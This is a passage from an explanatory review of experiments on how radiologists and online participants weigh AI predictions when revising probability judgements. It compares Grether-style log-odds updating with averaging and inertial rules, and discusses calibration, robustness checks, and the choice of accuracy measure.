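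The researchers made a similar comparison for the three regions from the section on correlation neglect. The table shows how AI assistance changed the deviation from the diagnostic standard in each region. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Region | Observed | Neglect model | Model without correlation neglect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI helps | −0.095 | −0.018 | −0.143 |
| Ambiguous | +0.032 | +0.001 | −0.008 |
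| AI hurts | +0.042 | +0.023 | −0.060 |

Only the neglect model predicts harm in the region where the AI should hurt, but it predicts less than a fifth of the observed improvement where the AI should help. It also predicts almost none of the harm in the ambiguous region, which contains about half the cases.

Part of the gap may be due to chance. The researchers used each radiologist's unaided report to assign cases to regions, and an unusually high or low report tends to be followed by a more typical one, with or without the AI. The observed effects include this shift, but the model's predictions do not, because they start from the unaided report.

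### Other findings and other methods

The researchers preregistered which findings they would study, but not the updating model or the tests, so it matters whether the results hold under reasonable changes to the analysis. The table shows *b* and then *d* for each model in five other versions of the analysis, including the first public one from July 2023.

| Version | Neglect | Single-finding | All-findings |
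| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten findings with AI predictions | 0.26, 1.07 | 0.20, 1.01 | 0.60, 1.01 |
| "Abnormal" judgement only | 0.24, 0.89 | −0.03, 1.10 | 0.12, 1.10 |
| Empirical likelihood | 0.26, 0.88 | 0.12, 0.97 | −0.01, 0.99 |
| Recalibrated unaided reports | 0.60, 0.64 | 0.15, 0.90 | 1.10, 0.89 |
| July 2023 version | 0.29, 1.10 | 0.34, 1.08 | 0.35, 1.05 |

The researchers selected the neglect model every time. Its *b* stays between 0.24 and 0.29 except when they recalibrate the reports. In the other two models, *b* depends heavily on the method and the findings, as often happens when a model fits badly. The all-findings estimate of 0.53 is therefore not good evidence that radiologists give the AI about half the weight it deserves.

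Two of these checks are weaker than they look. One is the version with ten findings. It has 57,100 pairs, but the specialists judged only about 4% of these cases positive, which is below the 5% floor the researchers put on reported probabilities. Many of the radiologists' changes of mind will have happened below that floor, where the regression can't detect them.

The "abnormal" judgement is about whether anything at all is wrong with the patient. The specialists judged 19% of patients abnormal, while the participants' average assessment was positive for 51%. Because the two groups disagree so much, an update term based on the specialists' standard may be a poor guide to how the participants should have responded to the AI. The neglect model still fits better than the alternatives here, with p-values of 0.011 and 0.005, but by a much smaller margin in the J-statistic (2.97 against 7.86 and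 7.22).

Agarwal and colleagues ran their check with squared terms only on the neglect model's update term, so the check supports using a linear equation but doesn't help choose between the models.

Another possibility is that radiologists raise their estimates when the AI reports a high probability but never lower them, perhaps because they fear being sued for ruling out a condition. The simplest such rule is to report the larger of one's own probability and the AI's. This rule can't explain why radiologists lowered their estimates, on average, when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and the neglect model fits the data better. But this check rules out only an extreme version of the idea, so radiologists could still be more willing to raise their estimates than to lower them.

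### What recalibration does to each claim

The most awkward check recalibrates the unaided reports, which are too high on average. This raises *b* in the neglect model from 0.26 to 0.60 and lowers *d* from 0.88 to 0.64.

Automation neglect almost disappears after calibration. The gap between the weights shrinks from 0.62 to 0.04, and each weight has a standard error of 0.02. In the all-findings model, the gap reverses, which suggests automation bias. Agarwal and colleagues describe their results as robust to calibration. That is fair for the choice of model, but not for the claim that radiologists give the AI much less weight than their own reading.

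The claim that radiologists under-react to the AI in absolute terms holds up better, because a weight of 0.60 is still well below 1. It does imply a much smaller error, since evidence that should multiply the odds by 6 would multiply them by 2.9, instead of by 1.6 as under the lower weight.

The finding of correlation neglect also holds, but with weaker support. The neglect model still fits best, but its J-statistic rises to 93. All three models fit poorly, so the neglect model could fit better than the others for some reason other than correlation neglect.

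The recalibrated weights are not clearly more accurate than the original ones, because the researchers appear to have recalibrated only the reports made without the AI. Suppose a radiologist ignores the AI and says 20% both times, and recalibration turns the first 20% into 12%. The log-odds then go from −1.99 to −1.39, which looks like a *d* of 0.70 even though the radiologist's opinion didn't change.

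This mismatch could also raise *b*. Radiologists and the AI tend to assign high risk to the same patients, so if the estimate of *d* is too low, the regression may attribute some of the influence of the radiologist's own opinion to the AI. Until someone recalibrates both reports, the evidence that radiologists underuse the AI is stronger than the evidence that they underuse it more than they underuse their own information.

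### What changed after 2023

In the July 2023 version, Agarwal and colleagues considered a wider range of models, based on twelve sets of information that radiologists might take into account. Some of these sets included the patient's clinical history. The main table shows six of the models, with estimates of *b* ranging from 0.19 to 0.35, all far below *d*.

The researchers' method of choosing between models has changed more than their estimates. In 2023, they judged each model on its own set of between 5 and 13 conditions. Their criterion was the J-statistic minus about 4.2 points for each condition beyond the number of estimated parameters. The neglect model had the highest J-statistic of the six, 18.23, which normally indicates the worst fit. It still scored best because it had 13 conditions, while the model that allowed for everything except the clinical history had a J-statistic of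 0.17 but only 5 conditions.

That result was open to doubt because a different penalty might have selected a different model. The 2026 comparison is more convincing because it tests all three models against the same five conditions with the same weights, and the neglect model now has the lowest J-statistic.

The 2023 equation also had a constant of 0.40, which means that radiologists raised their log-odds by 0.40 whatever the AI predicted. The 2026 equation has no constant, and the estimate of *d* in the neglect model has dropped from 1.10 to 0.88. These changes are probably connected. Before adding the AI's evidence, a radiologist whose own log-odds are −2 (a probability of 12%) ends up at −1.80 with the 2023 weights and −1.76 with the 2026 weights. The difference is much larger for a radiologist who starts at 50%, because the 2023 equation moves them to 60% and the 2026 equation keeps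 them at 50%.

A *d* of 0.88 could mean that radiologists discount their own opinion when they see the AI's, or that seeing any AI prediction makes them report slightly higher numbers. The data contain few cases that distinguish these explanations, because most reports are low and the two nearly agree for low reports. The estimate of *b* is less affected by this problem, since it barely changed between the two versions.

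### Differences between radiologists

These estimates give every radiologist the same two weights. The researchers also estimated separate weights for each person. With only 100 or 240 pairs per radiologist, an individual estimate can be far off by chance, so they pulled each one toward the group average, moving the less precise estimates more.

In the 2023 version, most radiologists had a *b* between 0.1 and 0.4 and a *d* between 1.0 and 1.2. Radiologists in that range behave differently, but nearly all of them underuse the AI. Suppose a radiologist starts at 20%, *d* is 1, and the AI's evidence should raise the estimate to 60%. The radiologist would move to 23% with a *b* of 0.1 and to 34% with a *b* of 0.4. In the 2026 version, individual weights are again centred near the group estimates. Both sets of estimates use raw reports, so some of the variation could come from differences in how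 people use the slider.

The share of radiologists who improved with the AI, 48%, is weaker evidence of individual differences than it seems, because about half would appear to improve by chance even if the AI had no effect on anyone. A trait that predicts who gains would be better evidence. Yu and colleagues found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted this, but they did not test whether radiologists knew how accurate they were.

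### Knowing how good you are

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, tested this with a task that needs no training, so they could recruit far more people than a study of radiologists could. In a preregistered experiment, they showed 732 online participants 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. Half of the people pictured were aged 16 to 19 and half were 23 to 26, so every question had a definite answer.

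The researchers randomly assigned 493 participants to see an AI's prediction for half of the photographs. The other 239 participants never saw one. Those in the first group knew that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best, and that its probabilities were calibrated. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone.

Caplin and colleagues measured each participant's ability and calibration on the photographs they judged without AI predictions. *Ability* is the share of photographs a participant got right, counting any probability above 50% as "over 21". *Calibration* depends on the gap between a participant's average confidence and their accuracy. Confidence is the probability a participant gives to the answer they favor, so someone who says 10% is 90% confident that the person is under 21. A participant who averages 80% confidence but gets 65% right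 has a gap of 15 points. A smaller gap means better calibration, whether the participant is overconfident or underconfident.

The AI raised average accuracy from 65.5% to 72.4%. People with lower ability gained more, and among people of equal ability, those with better calibration gained more. People one standard deviation below average in ability and one above average in calibration gained nearly 10 percentage points. Even so, 68% of participants with AI did worse than they would have by copying its answers.

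If the test of ability is noisy and calibration is correlated with true ability, the estimated effect of calibration may reflect differences in ability that the test did not capture. Caplin and colleagues addressed this measurement error by repeatedly splitting the photographs in two and using each person's score on one part as an instrument for their score on the other. The estimated effect grew from 1.35 to 1.84 points per standard deviation and remained statistically significant.

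It is less clear that self-knowledge is what matters, because about 80% of the participants were overconfident. If two overconfident people are equally accurate, the better-calibrated one is the less confident one. Less confident people may follow the AI more often, which helps when the AI is better than almost everyone. Data on underconfident people could distinguish the two explanations, because better calibration would make them more confident, but the experiment had too few of them.

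The researchers also looked separately at photographs the AI got right and wrong. When the AI was right, participants gained 2.5 points less for each standard deviation of overconfidence. When it was wrong, less confident participants seemed to lose more accuracy, but the estimate was too imprecise to be sure. This fits the idea that overconfidence lowers the weight people give an AI, though the experiment measured gains in accuracy, not the weights in Grether's equation.

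### The same question for radiologists

Martin, who worked on the face experiment, ran a similar analysis on the radiology data. The first version, from June 2026, covers the two main findings and the 68 radiologists in designs 2 and 3. Martin measured accuracy and calibration on half of the patients and the gain from AI on the other half, so that luck on a particular case could not affect both. In the November version, Martin extended the analysis to all 227 radiologists and 15 findings, and measured each radiologist's traits after leaving out the patient whose result is being predicted.

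The table compares the results in percentage points of accuracy, with standard errors in brackets where available. The last two columns show how the gain from AI changes with a one-standard-deviation increase in each trait, holding the other constant.

| Study | Average gain from AI | Higher unaided accuracy | Better calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caplin and colleagues | 6.16 (0.47) | −2.16 (0.57) | +1.35 (0.54) |
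| Martin, June 2026 | 1.79 (0.67) | −1.45 (0.93) | +1.86 (0.95) |
| Martin, November 2026 | 0.52 | −0.69 (0.25) | +0.49 (0.22) |

The directions agree, which is some evidence that the pattern extends from guessing ages to expert work. The effects in the November version are small in absolute terms but about as large as the average gain from AI, so they could determine whether a radiologist benefits.

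The evidence for calibration is fragile, however. Martin reports sixteen versions of the November analysis, which vary the designs, the diagnostic standard and the definition of calibration. All of them point in the same direction, but the 95% confidence interval excludes zero in only seven. One of the other nine uses a more common definition of calibration, which compares reported probabilities with how often the condition was present. Another uses a subsample of 140 radiologists, the same number that Yu and colleagues studied. In that subsample, accuracy doesn't significantly predict the gain either, so the apparent disagreement with Yu and colleagues may be partly due to sample size.

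More accurate radiologists also tend to be better calibrated. Martin's estimates with one trait and with both imply a correlation of roughly 0.7 between accuracy and calibration in the November data. The June version predicts a gain of 5.1 points for radiologists one standard deviation below average in accuracy and one above in calibration, but hardly any radiologists fit that description if the correlation is similar there. A hospital that gave the AI only to its best-calibrated radiologists would mostly be choosing its most accurate ones. The two associations would then roughly cancel, which is why calibration does not predict the gain when Martin leaves accuracy out.

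Training might be more useful than selection. Caplin and colleagues calculate that AI reduced the gap in accuracy between participants at the 75th and 25th percentiles by 34%, and would have reduced it by 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated. But they did not train anyone. The calculation assumes that people who learn to be well calibrated would use the AI as well as people who already are, which neither study tests.

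### Change with experience

Radiologists' use of AI may also change over time. About 60% of the participants in the radiology experiment had used AI tools before, but most were new to this one and worked with it only briefly. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, used data from more than 100,000 scans to follow nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs.

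The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They also differed widely from one another, with some rejecting half of the AI's positive findings and others accepting nearly all of them.

Rejections may have fallen because radiologists learned to give the AI more weight, or because the AI or the patients changed. We also can't tell from the rejection rate alone whether the radiologists were right to reject. Still, a drop this large is a reason not to treat a *b* of 0.26 as a permanent feature of how radiologists use AI. Repeating the paired-report experiment with the same people after a year of regular use would show whether the weight rises and whether they learn to allow for the overlap.

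## Rival accounts of how people revise a belief after AI advice

Grether's equation assumes that people revise their beliefs by adding up evidence in log-odds. If radiologists do something else, such as moving part of the way toward the AI's number, a regression will still return values for *b* and *d*. But those values would describe a rule the radiologists don't follow, and some of the apparent neglect could come from fitting the wrong equation.

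Kovach and colleagues compared the equation with two alternatives that economists have proposed for people who don't know how an adviser reaches its recommendations. They used a much simpler task than reading X-rays.

### Guessing ages with a yes-or-no adviser

The 377 participants, recruited online in the United States, saw the same 160 photographs of faces that Caplin and colleagues had used and reported the probability that each person was over 21. A message from an "AI Assistant" then told them that the person was more likely over 21 or more likely under 21, without giving a probability. Participants could then change their answer. Either report could determine their bonus, so they had a reason to take both seriously. This produced 60,252 usable pairs of reports.

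The AI was right about 76% of the photographs. Participants were right 61.8% of the time before seeing its recommendation and 66.2% afterwards, if any probability above 50% counts as an answer of "over 21". Even with the AI's help, 91% of participants were less accurate than the AI alone.

The researchers told a random half of the participants how accurate the AI was overall, and how often it was right about people over and under 21. This made almost no difference to how participants updated their beliefs. Participants may have had little to learn from the information, because the uninformed group guessed on average that the AI was right 67% of the time, and the informed group guessed 68%.

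Participants left their answer unchanged in 78.6% of cases. When they did change it, the size of the change depended on whether the AI agreed with them:

- When participants were at least 90% sure and the AI agreed, they moved by less than 1 percentage point on average.
- When they put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less and the AI said "over 21", their average report rose from 2.5% to 31.8%.
- When they were at least 90% sure of "over 21" and the AI said "under 21", their average report fell from 97.6% to 77.6%.
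- When they were only slightly on the other side of 50% from the AI, they moved by about 8 points.

### Three rules

The *two-weight rule* is Grether's equation with a constant added. With the values that fit these data best, it is

log-odds after advice = 0.51 × update term + 0.78 × own log-odds + 0.14

The constant allows for a general lean toward "over 21". The researchers assumed correlation neglect, so the update term depends only on the recommendation. The AI recommended "over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not. An "over 21" recommendation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2.75 and an update term of +1.01, while the update term for "under 21" is −1.39.

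The *Contraction Rule* comes from Ke, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Learning from a Black Box*. They argue that someone who knows almost nothing about how an algorithm works cannot apply Bayes' rule, because they have no likelihoods to put into it. Instead, the person translates each recommendation into a belief that would fit it, and moves a fixed fraction of the way there. Ke and colleagues derive the rule from two main requirements. If one person is more confident than another before a recommendation, they must not be less confident after it, and people must eventually come round if enough independent advisers tell them the same thing. In the face experiment, the estimates are

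belief after "over 21" = 0.70 × own belief + 0.30 × 85%

belief after "under 21" = 0.77 × own belief + 0.23 × 14%

*Weighted Inertial Updating* comes from Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2025), in *Inertial Updating with General Information*. A recommendation rules out some beliefs, and people look for the nearest belief that it still allows. "More likely over 21" allows anything from 50% upward. Someone who already says 70% has no reason to move, while for someone who says 10% the nearest allowed belief is 50%. The weighted version lets people go only part of the way, since they may not fully trust the source. The estimated rule is

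belief after contradicting advice = 0.44 × own belief + 0.56 × 50%

Advice that confirms a participant's belief does not change it. In a *subjective* version, the researchers also estimate what participants take "more likely" to mean. They estimate that participants take "over 21" to mean 68% instead of 50% and "under 21" to mean 41%, and that they put a weight of 0.59 on their own belief.

### Why log-odds fail at the extremes

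The table applies the three estimated rules to five cases, all expressed as the probability that the person is over 21. The Bayesian column assumes that the participant's impression and the AI's recommendation are conditionally independent.

| Own belief and AI's recommendation | Average report afterwards | Bayes' rule | Two-weight rule | Contraction Rule | Weighted Inertial Updating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
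| 2.5%, "over 21" | 32% | 7% | 10% | 27% | 29% |
| 45%, "over 21" | about 53% | 69% | 62% | 57% | 48% |
| 70%, "over 21" | about 70% | 87% | 79% | 75% | 70% |
| 98%, "over 21" | about 98% | 99% | 98% | 94% | 98% |
| 98%, "under 21" | 78% | 91% | 91% | 78% | 71% |

The two-weight rule does badly in the first row because the same shift in log-odds changes a probability less near 0% than near 50%. A small shift changes a probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*) times the shift, a factor of 0.25 at 50% but only 0.024 at 2.5%. With *b* = 0.51, the recommendation "over 21" adds 0.52 to the log-odds, which would raise a participant's belief from 50% to 63%, but from 2.5% to only 4%. The rule's prediction reaches 10% only because its other two terms also raise low beliefs.

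A higher *b* would not solve the problem. Under Bayes' rule, moving someone from 2.5% to 31.8% requires a likelihood ratio of about 18. The same evidence would move someone from 45% to 94%, but participants near 45% moved by only about 8 points. The rule predicts the largest changes among people who are unsure, whereas in this experiment the largest changes came from confident people whom the AI contradicted.

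The other rules fail in different ways. The Contraction Rule predicts that a participant already at 98% will drop to 94% even after the AI agrees, because it draws everyone toward 85%. Weighted Inertial Updating predicts too small a change for people who start just below 50%. Its subjective version does better there, predicting 54%.

All these rules also describe averages that may fit few individual reports. Participants kept their first answer in 78.6% of cases, but that answer and the AI's recommendation fell on the same side of 50% in only 62.5% of cases. Even if participants never changed their answer when the AI agreed with them, they must have kept it in at least about 43% of the cases where the AI contradicted them. Under Weighted Inertial Updating, anyone who gives the AI some weight should change their answer whenever the AI contradicts them. People may instead first decide whether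 to take the AI seriously and, if they do, change their answer by a large amount.

### Fit and flexibility

To compare the rules, Kovach and colleagues estimated each one on a random 70% of the reports, used it to predict the other 30%, and repeated this 100 times. They also calculated two other measures.

*Completeness* is the share of the predictable variation that a rule captures. A rule that predicts no updating scores 0%, and the best possible prediction from the first report and the recommendation scores 100%. *Restrictiveness* measures how badly a rule fits made-up updating behaviour. If a rule can fit almost any behaviour, its fit to the real data is only weak evidence for it. In the made-up behaviour used for the figures below, people always move toward the recommendation, and a higher first belief never leads to a lower second one.

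| Rule | Free parameters | Mean squared error | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-weight | 3 | 0.0402 | 42% | 4% |
| Contraction | 4 | 0.0336 | 91% | 2% |
| Weighted Inertial Updating | 1 | 0.0336 | 91% | 57% |
| Subjective version | 3 | 0.0330 | 95% | 8% |

Weighted Inertial Updating has the most impressive result because it matches the Contraction Rule with one parameter instead of four. The ranking stays the same when the researchers hold out whole participants or whole photographs, and when they allow that people who report 0% or 100% may not be certain.

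The rules differ less in practice than the gaps in completeness make it seem. A squared error of 0.0402 corresponds to a typical miss of 20 percentage points, and 0.0330 to one of 18. People's first answers and the recommendation together do not predict most of what they did after the advice.

The best-fitting rule also varied between people. When the researchers fitted the three main rules to each participant separately, the two-weight rule fit 38% of participants best, a larger share than either rival. When compared only with the subjective version of Inertial Updating, it was still the better fit for 38%. Two of the three researchers helped develop Inertial Updating, but they had preregistered the plan to compare it with Grether-style rules on held-out data. They added the Contraction Rule later.

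The experiment cannot show how people respond to several advisers, the case in which the rules' predictions differ most. Suppose a participant starts at 2.5% and receives five independent "over 21" recommendations, each as reliable as this AI's. A Bayesian would reach 80% and approach certainty with further advice. Under the estimated Contraction Rule, the participant would reach 71% and never pass 85%. Under weighted Inertial Updating, they would stop just short of 50%.

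### Could these participants still be Bayesians?

Participants did not know how the AI worked, so they could have been applying Bayes' rule to mistaken beliefs about it. This explanation is hard to refute. Dominiak and colleagues prove that almost any response to this kind of information is consistent with Bayes' rule if the researcher is free to choose the person's beliefs about how the information arises.

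Bayes' rule only requires the possible later beliefs to average out to the current one, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose someone at 40% would move to 50% after hearing "over 21" and to 35% after hearing "under 21". This is consistent with Bayes' rule if they expected to hear "over 21" a third of the time, since a third of 50 plus two thirds of 35 is 40.

The same requirement can reveal behaviour that no beliefs would justify. Participants who started near 70% did not move on average when the AI predicted "over 21", but moved down when it predicted "under 21". If a person did this consistently, their later beliefs would average less than 70% however often they expected each prediction, so they should have started lower.

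The case of very confident participants is less clear. Someone whose belief rises from 2.5% to 31.8% after a contradiction, and falls by less than 1 point after a confirmation, could be a Bayesian who expects the AI to contradict them at most 3% of the time. But the AI was wrong about 24% of the photographs, so contradictions were probably much more common. Participants had 160 rounds to notice this, and their updating did not change during the experiment.

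Some participants may have left their answers unchanged simply because a small revision did not seem worth the trouble of moving the slider. Kovach and colleagues had told participants that they could leave their answer as it was. Participants who kept an extreme answer after the AI agreed with them spent a median of only 2 extra seconds on the decision.

### Averaging with a constant weight

CheXpert gave radiologists a probability rather than a verbal recommendation, which simplifies both alternatives to the two-weight rule. A prediction of 40% is consistent with only one belief, so Inertial Updating has no range of beliefs that people can leave unchanged. It becomes a weighted average of the person's own probability and the AI's. The Contraction Rule reduces to the same average if people give all of the AI's predictions the same weight.

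Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, use the term *naïve advice weighting* for giving an algorithm's prediction a constant weight. They study people who sometimes know things that the algorithm does not. Such people should depart from its prediction when they have useful private information and follow it closely otherwise, but a constant weight keeps them from doing either.

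Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 units of each of two products. The manager predicts 160 for the first because it is about to go on promotion, which the algorithm's prediction doesn't take into account. For the second, the manager has no extra information and predicts 120 on a hunch. If the manager then gives the algorithm a weight of one half, the revised predictions are 130 and 110. This discards half of the manager's adjustment for the promotion and keeps half of the hunch.

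Balakrishnan and colleagues asked online participants to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, which raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, they showed participants which features the algorithm used, and error fell by 25%. In a third, they steered participants away from averaging and toward using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. This reduced error by 34%.

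Under the last approach, a radiologist would start from the AI's probability and adjust it only for information the AI had no access to, such as the patient's history. This would address the overlap directly, because evidence from the X-ray would count only once. The drawback is that the radiologist would also disregard anything they see in the image that the AI misses.

Even when revision is modeled as a simple weighted average, the estimated weight on the advice depends on the estimation method. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a forecasting experiment with 69 participants. The weight on a personal AI's recommendation was 0.55 when the researchers fitted a single weight to all the rounds. It was 0.41 when they averaged the share of the gap between forecast and advice that participants closed, leaving out rounds with small gaps. The first method gives more influence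 to rounds in which the participant and the adviser were far apart. The weights on a human expert's advice were almost the same as those on the AI's, at 0.55 with the first method and 0.44 with the second.

### How far this carries over to radiologists

Kovach and colleagues also found that when CheXpert's prediction was above 66% or below 33%, radiologists changed their reports more if the prediction contradicted an extreme unaided report, and less if their unaided report was in the middle. They call this evidence suggestive, and they did not run the full comparison of the rules on the radiologists' data.

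Noise could produce the same pattern. The online participants revised a number they had given seconds earlier, whereas the radiologists in design 2 read the X-ray again weeks later. If a radiologist's first report was low by chance and the second was more typical, the change could look like a large response to AI advice that contradicted the first report. Agarwal and colleagues correct for this noise with instrumental variables, but a plot of one report against the other does not.

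Because of the second reading, radiologists also could not simply leave the slider where it was, even in design 3, where both reports came from one session. The high rate of unchanged answers in the face experiment is therefore weak evidence about radiologists.

Expertise might also matter. The online participants were guessing, and many of their confident answers must have been wrong, so they had more reason to change their minds substantially when the AI contradicted them than a specialist who has seen a clear X-ray would. However, the more confident participants gave the AI less weight, and the same could be true of radiologists.

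Kovach and colleagues re-plotted data from a 2022 experiment in which Vodrahalli and colleagues gave people identical advice, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. People updated their beliefs similarly under both labels, so the results do not suggest that AI is special as a source of advice.

### What the choice of rule changes

In the face experiment, whether participants appear to show automation neglect depends on the updating rule. Under the two-weight rule, they gave the AI a weight of 0.51 and their own belief a weight of 0.78, which is automation neglect. Under weighted Inertial Updating, the same reports imply a weight of 0.56 on the belief the AI points to and 0.44 on their own. Kovach and colleagues caution that weights from different rules are not comparable, because each multiplies something different. This is a good reason to name the rule when describing anyone as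 "underweighting AI."

A single *b* can also hide errors in opposite directions. The average weight of about one half describes neither the participants at 45%, who moved far too little compared with Bayes' rule for independent signals, nor those at 2.5%, who moved far too much.

For radiologists, the claim that *d* is below 1 may be an artefact of Grether's equation. Seeing CheXpert's prediction closed about 18% of the gap between it and the radiologists' reports, roughly what would happen if they averaged the two probabilities with a weight of 0.2 on the AI's. Two radiologists who average in this way might start at 5% and 40%. If the AI's prediction is 5%, they end at 5% and 33%. The distance between them in log-odds shrinks to 0.88 of what it was, so their *d* would appear to be 0.88. If the AI's prediction is 40%, they end at 12% and 40%, and *d* would appear to be 0.63. In both cases,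 neither radiologist has lost confidence in their own reading in the sense that the equation suggests.

The evidence for correlation neglect depends even more on the choice of equation. Agarwal and colleagues compared three models that all add evidence in log-odds, so their test could not have selected averaging. In the face experiment, allowing for the overlap slightly improved the fit of the two-weight rule (squared error fell from 0.0402 to 0.0390), whereas Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite for radiologists. Averaging would also explain why radiologists raised their reports after uncertain predictions, which had seemed to favour the neglect model.

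Averaging and correlation neglect make different predictions when a radiologist already suspects disease. Suppose the base rate is 15%, the AI is calibrated, and both the radiologist and the AI say 60%. An averager stays at 60%. A radiologist with correlation neglect and the estimated weights counts the AI's report as further evidence and moves to 71%. If the AI says 40% instead, the averager drops to 56%, while the radiologist with correlation neglect rises to 67%. Agarwal and colleagues' data contain some pairs of reports like these, but not many, because most unaided reports are low. Adding an averaging rule to their comparison, with the same correction for noise, would directly test whether radiologists count shared evidence twice or average the two reports.

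## What the updating errors cost

The radiologists were no more accurate with the AI than without it, whichever rule they used to revise their reports. Comparing them with the Bayesian benchmark gives an idea of what they could have gained, and Agarwal and colleagues do this for the three groups of cases from the section on correlation neglect. The groups differ in whether the AI should help someone who ignores the overlap between the signals.

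The table shows how AI assistance changes the deviation from the diagnostic standard, with standard errors in brackets. Negative numbers are improvements. Agarwal and colleagues do not report the averages in the last row, which are calculated here by weighting each group by its share of cases.

| Group | Share | Observed | Bayesian | Automation neglect only | Both errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
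| AI helps | 25.1% | −0.095 (0.012) | −0.208 (0.022) | −0.143 (0.013) | −0.018 (0.003) |
| Ambiguous | 52.4% | +0.032 (0.004) | −0.010 (0.002) | −0.008 (0.001) | +0.001 (0.001) |
| AI hurts | 22.5% | +0.042 (0.009) | −0.085 (0.018) | −0.060 (0.011) | +0.023 (0.003) |
| Average (calculated here) | 100% | +0.002 | −0.077 | −0.054 | +0.001 |

The arithmetic is:

- Observed: 0.251 × (−0.095) + 0.524 × 0.032 + 0.225 × 0.042 = +0.002
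- Bayesian: 0.251 × (−0.208) + 0.524 × (−0.010) + 0.225 × (−0.085) = −0.077
- Automation neglect only: 0.251 × (−0.143) + 0.524 × (−0.008) + 0.225 × (−0.060) = −0.054
- Both errors: 0.251 × (−0.018) + 0.524 × 0.001 + 0.225 × 0.023 = +0.001

The observed average is close to the +0.003 that Agarwal and colleagues estimated directly from all three designs. It is also more reliable than the separate group effects, because chance errors can put cases in the wrong group, which can distort those effects but not the average over all groups.

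Bayesian updating lowers the average deviation by a third, from 0.226 to about 0.149. About two thirds of this reduction comes from the first group, which contains only a quarter of the cases.

### Which error costs more

With automation neglect alone, radiologists would still gain 0.054 of the possible 0.077, so underweighting the AI seems to reduce their gain by 0.023. Adding correlation neglect lowers it by another 0.055, to a tiny loss. By this calculation, correlation neglect accounts for about 70% of the total reduction. This is plausible because underweighting only shrinks a useful update, while correlation neglect can reverse it.

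However, the two behavioural models differ in more than correlation neglect. The model with only automation neglect has weights of 0.53 on the update term and 1.02 on the radiologist's own log-odds, compared with 0.26 and 0.88 in the model with both errors. The second step therefore halves the weight on the AI as well as changing the update term. If radiologists allowed for the overlap but kept the weight of 0.26, they would probably gain less than 0.054. If the gain shrank in proportion to the weight, it would be about 0.026. Underweighting would then account for a loss of about 0.05 and correlation neglect for about 0.03, which reverses their ranking.

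The weight of 0.53 is also unstable. Empirical likelihood gives a weight of about zero, in which case underweighting alone would explain the whole loss, but underweighting would explain very little of the loss if the weight were 1.10, the estimate from recalibrated reports.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, show what a cleaner split requires. They study people who must choose between their own answer and an AI's, and they compare three decision-makers:

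- an ideal one, who picks the better source in every case as far as the evidence allows
- a constrained one, who must follow the AI exactly as often as the participants did, but chooses the best cases for it
- the actual participants

The gap between the first two is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the gap between the last two is the loss from following it in the wrong cases. The two losses can be separated because the constrained decision-maker and the participants differ only in which cases they follow the AI. For the radiologists, the equivalent constrained decision-maker would have their estimated weights of 0.26 and 0.88 but the correct update term.

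Even then, the answer would depend on which error one corrects first. In the model by Amin and colleagues, a person who double-counts a large overlap with a weak AI does better with a weight of 0.26 than with 1. Correcting the underweighting first would make this person worse off, so underweighting would seem to help.

The model with both errors gets the average right only because its misses in the three groups cancel. It understates the improvement in the first group by 0.077 and the harm in the other two by 0.031 and 0.019. The calculation is therefore a reason to suspect that correlation neglect is the more damaging error, but the size of each error's effect is very uncertain.

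### What absolute deviation rewards

These figures all rely on absolute deviation, which does not always reward correct beliefs. If the true chance of a condition is *p* and a radiologist reports *r*, the expected deviation is

*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r* = *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*r*

When the true chance *p* is below 50%, the expected deviation increases with the report *r*, so a report of 0% minimizes it. If *p* is 30%, the expected deviation is 0.42 for the correct report of 30% and 0.34 for a report of 10%.

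Squared error does not have this flaw. In the same example, its expected value is 0.21 for the correct report and 0.25 for the report of 10%. It is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that honest reports have the best expected score. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses squared error instead of absolute error for this reason in its reanalysis of an experiment on spotting deepfake videos. Agarwal and colleagues also used squared error to decide which radiologists won the accuracy bonus, but judged their performance by a different measure.

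The flaw matters here because most of the patients were healthy. The specialists judged 14.7% of cases positive, so a person who reported 0% for every patient would have an average deviation of 0.147. That is far better than the radiologists' 0.226 and about the same as the Bayesian's 0.149. A person who knew only the base rate and honestly reported 14.7% every time would do worse, at 0.251.

The choice of measure can also change how the AI compares with radiologists. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used data from design 1 and scored each report as 1 minus its deviation. On 65 test X-rays, the AI alone scored 0.697 for airspace opacity, while radiologists who had seen its predictions scored 0.771. For cardiomediastinal abnormality, the AI was slightly ahead, at 0.768 against 0.743. But by AUC, CheXpert outperformed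 69% of unaided radiologists on each finding. Its inflated probabilities probably lowered its score for opacity, but they don't affect the AUC. If the test X-rays had a typical share of positive cases, reporting 0% for every patient would have scored about 0.85, higher than the AI or the radiologists scored on either finding.

Absolute deviation could therefore make good updating look harmful. Suppose a radiologist reports 10%, sees an AI prediction of 40%, and correctly revises the report to 30%. The expected deviation rises from 0.34 to 0.42. For a Bayesian who starts from calibrated reports, updating cannot increase the average deviation across all AI predictions, but it can increase the deviation within a particular range of them. The larger deviations that Agarwal and colleagues found for AI predictions between 20% and 60% therefore do not by themselves show that the radiologists updated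 badly.

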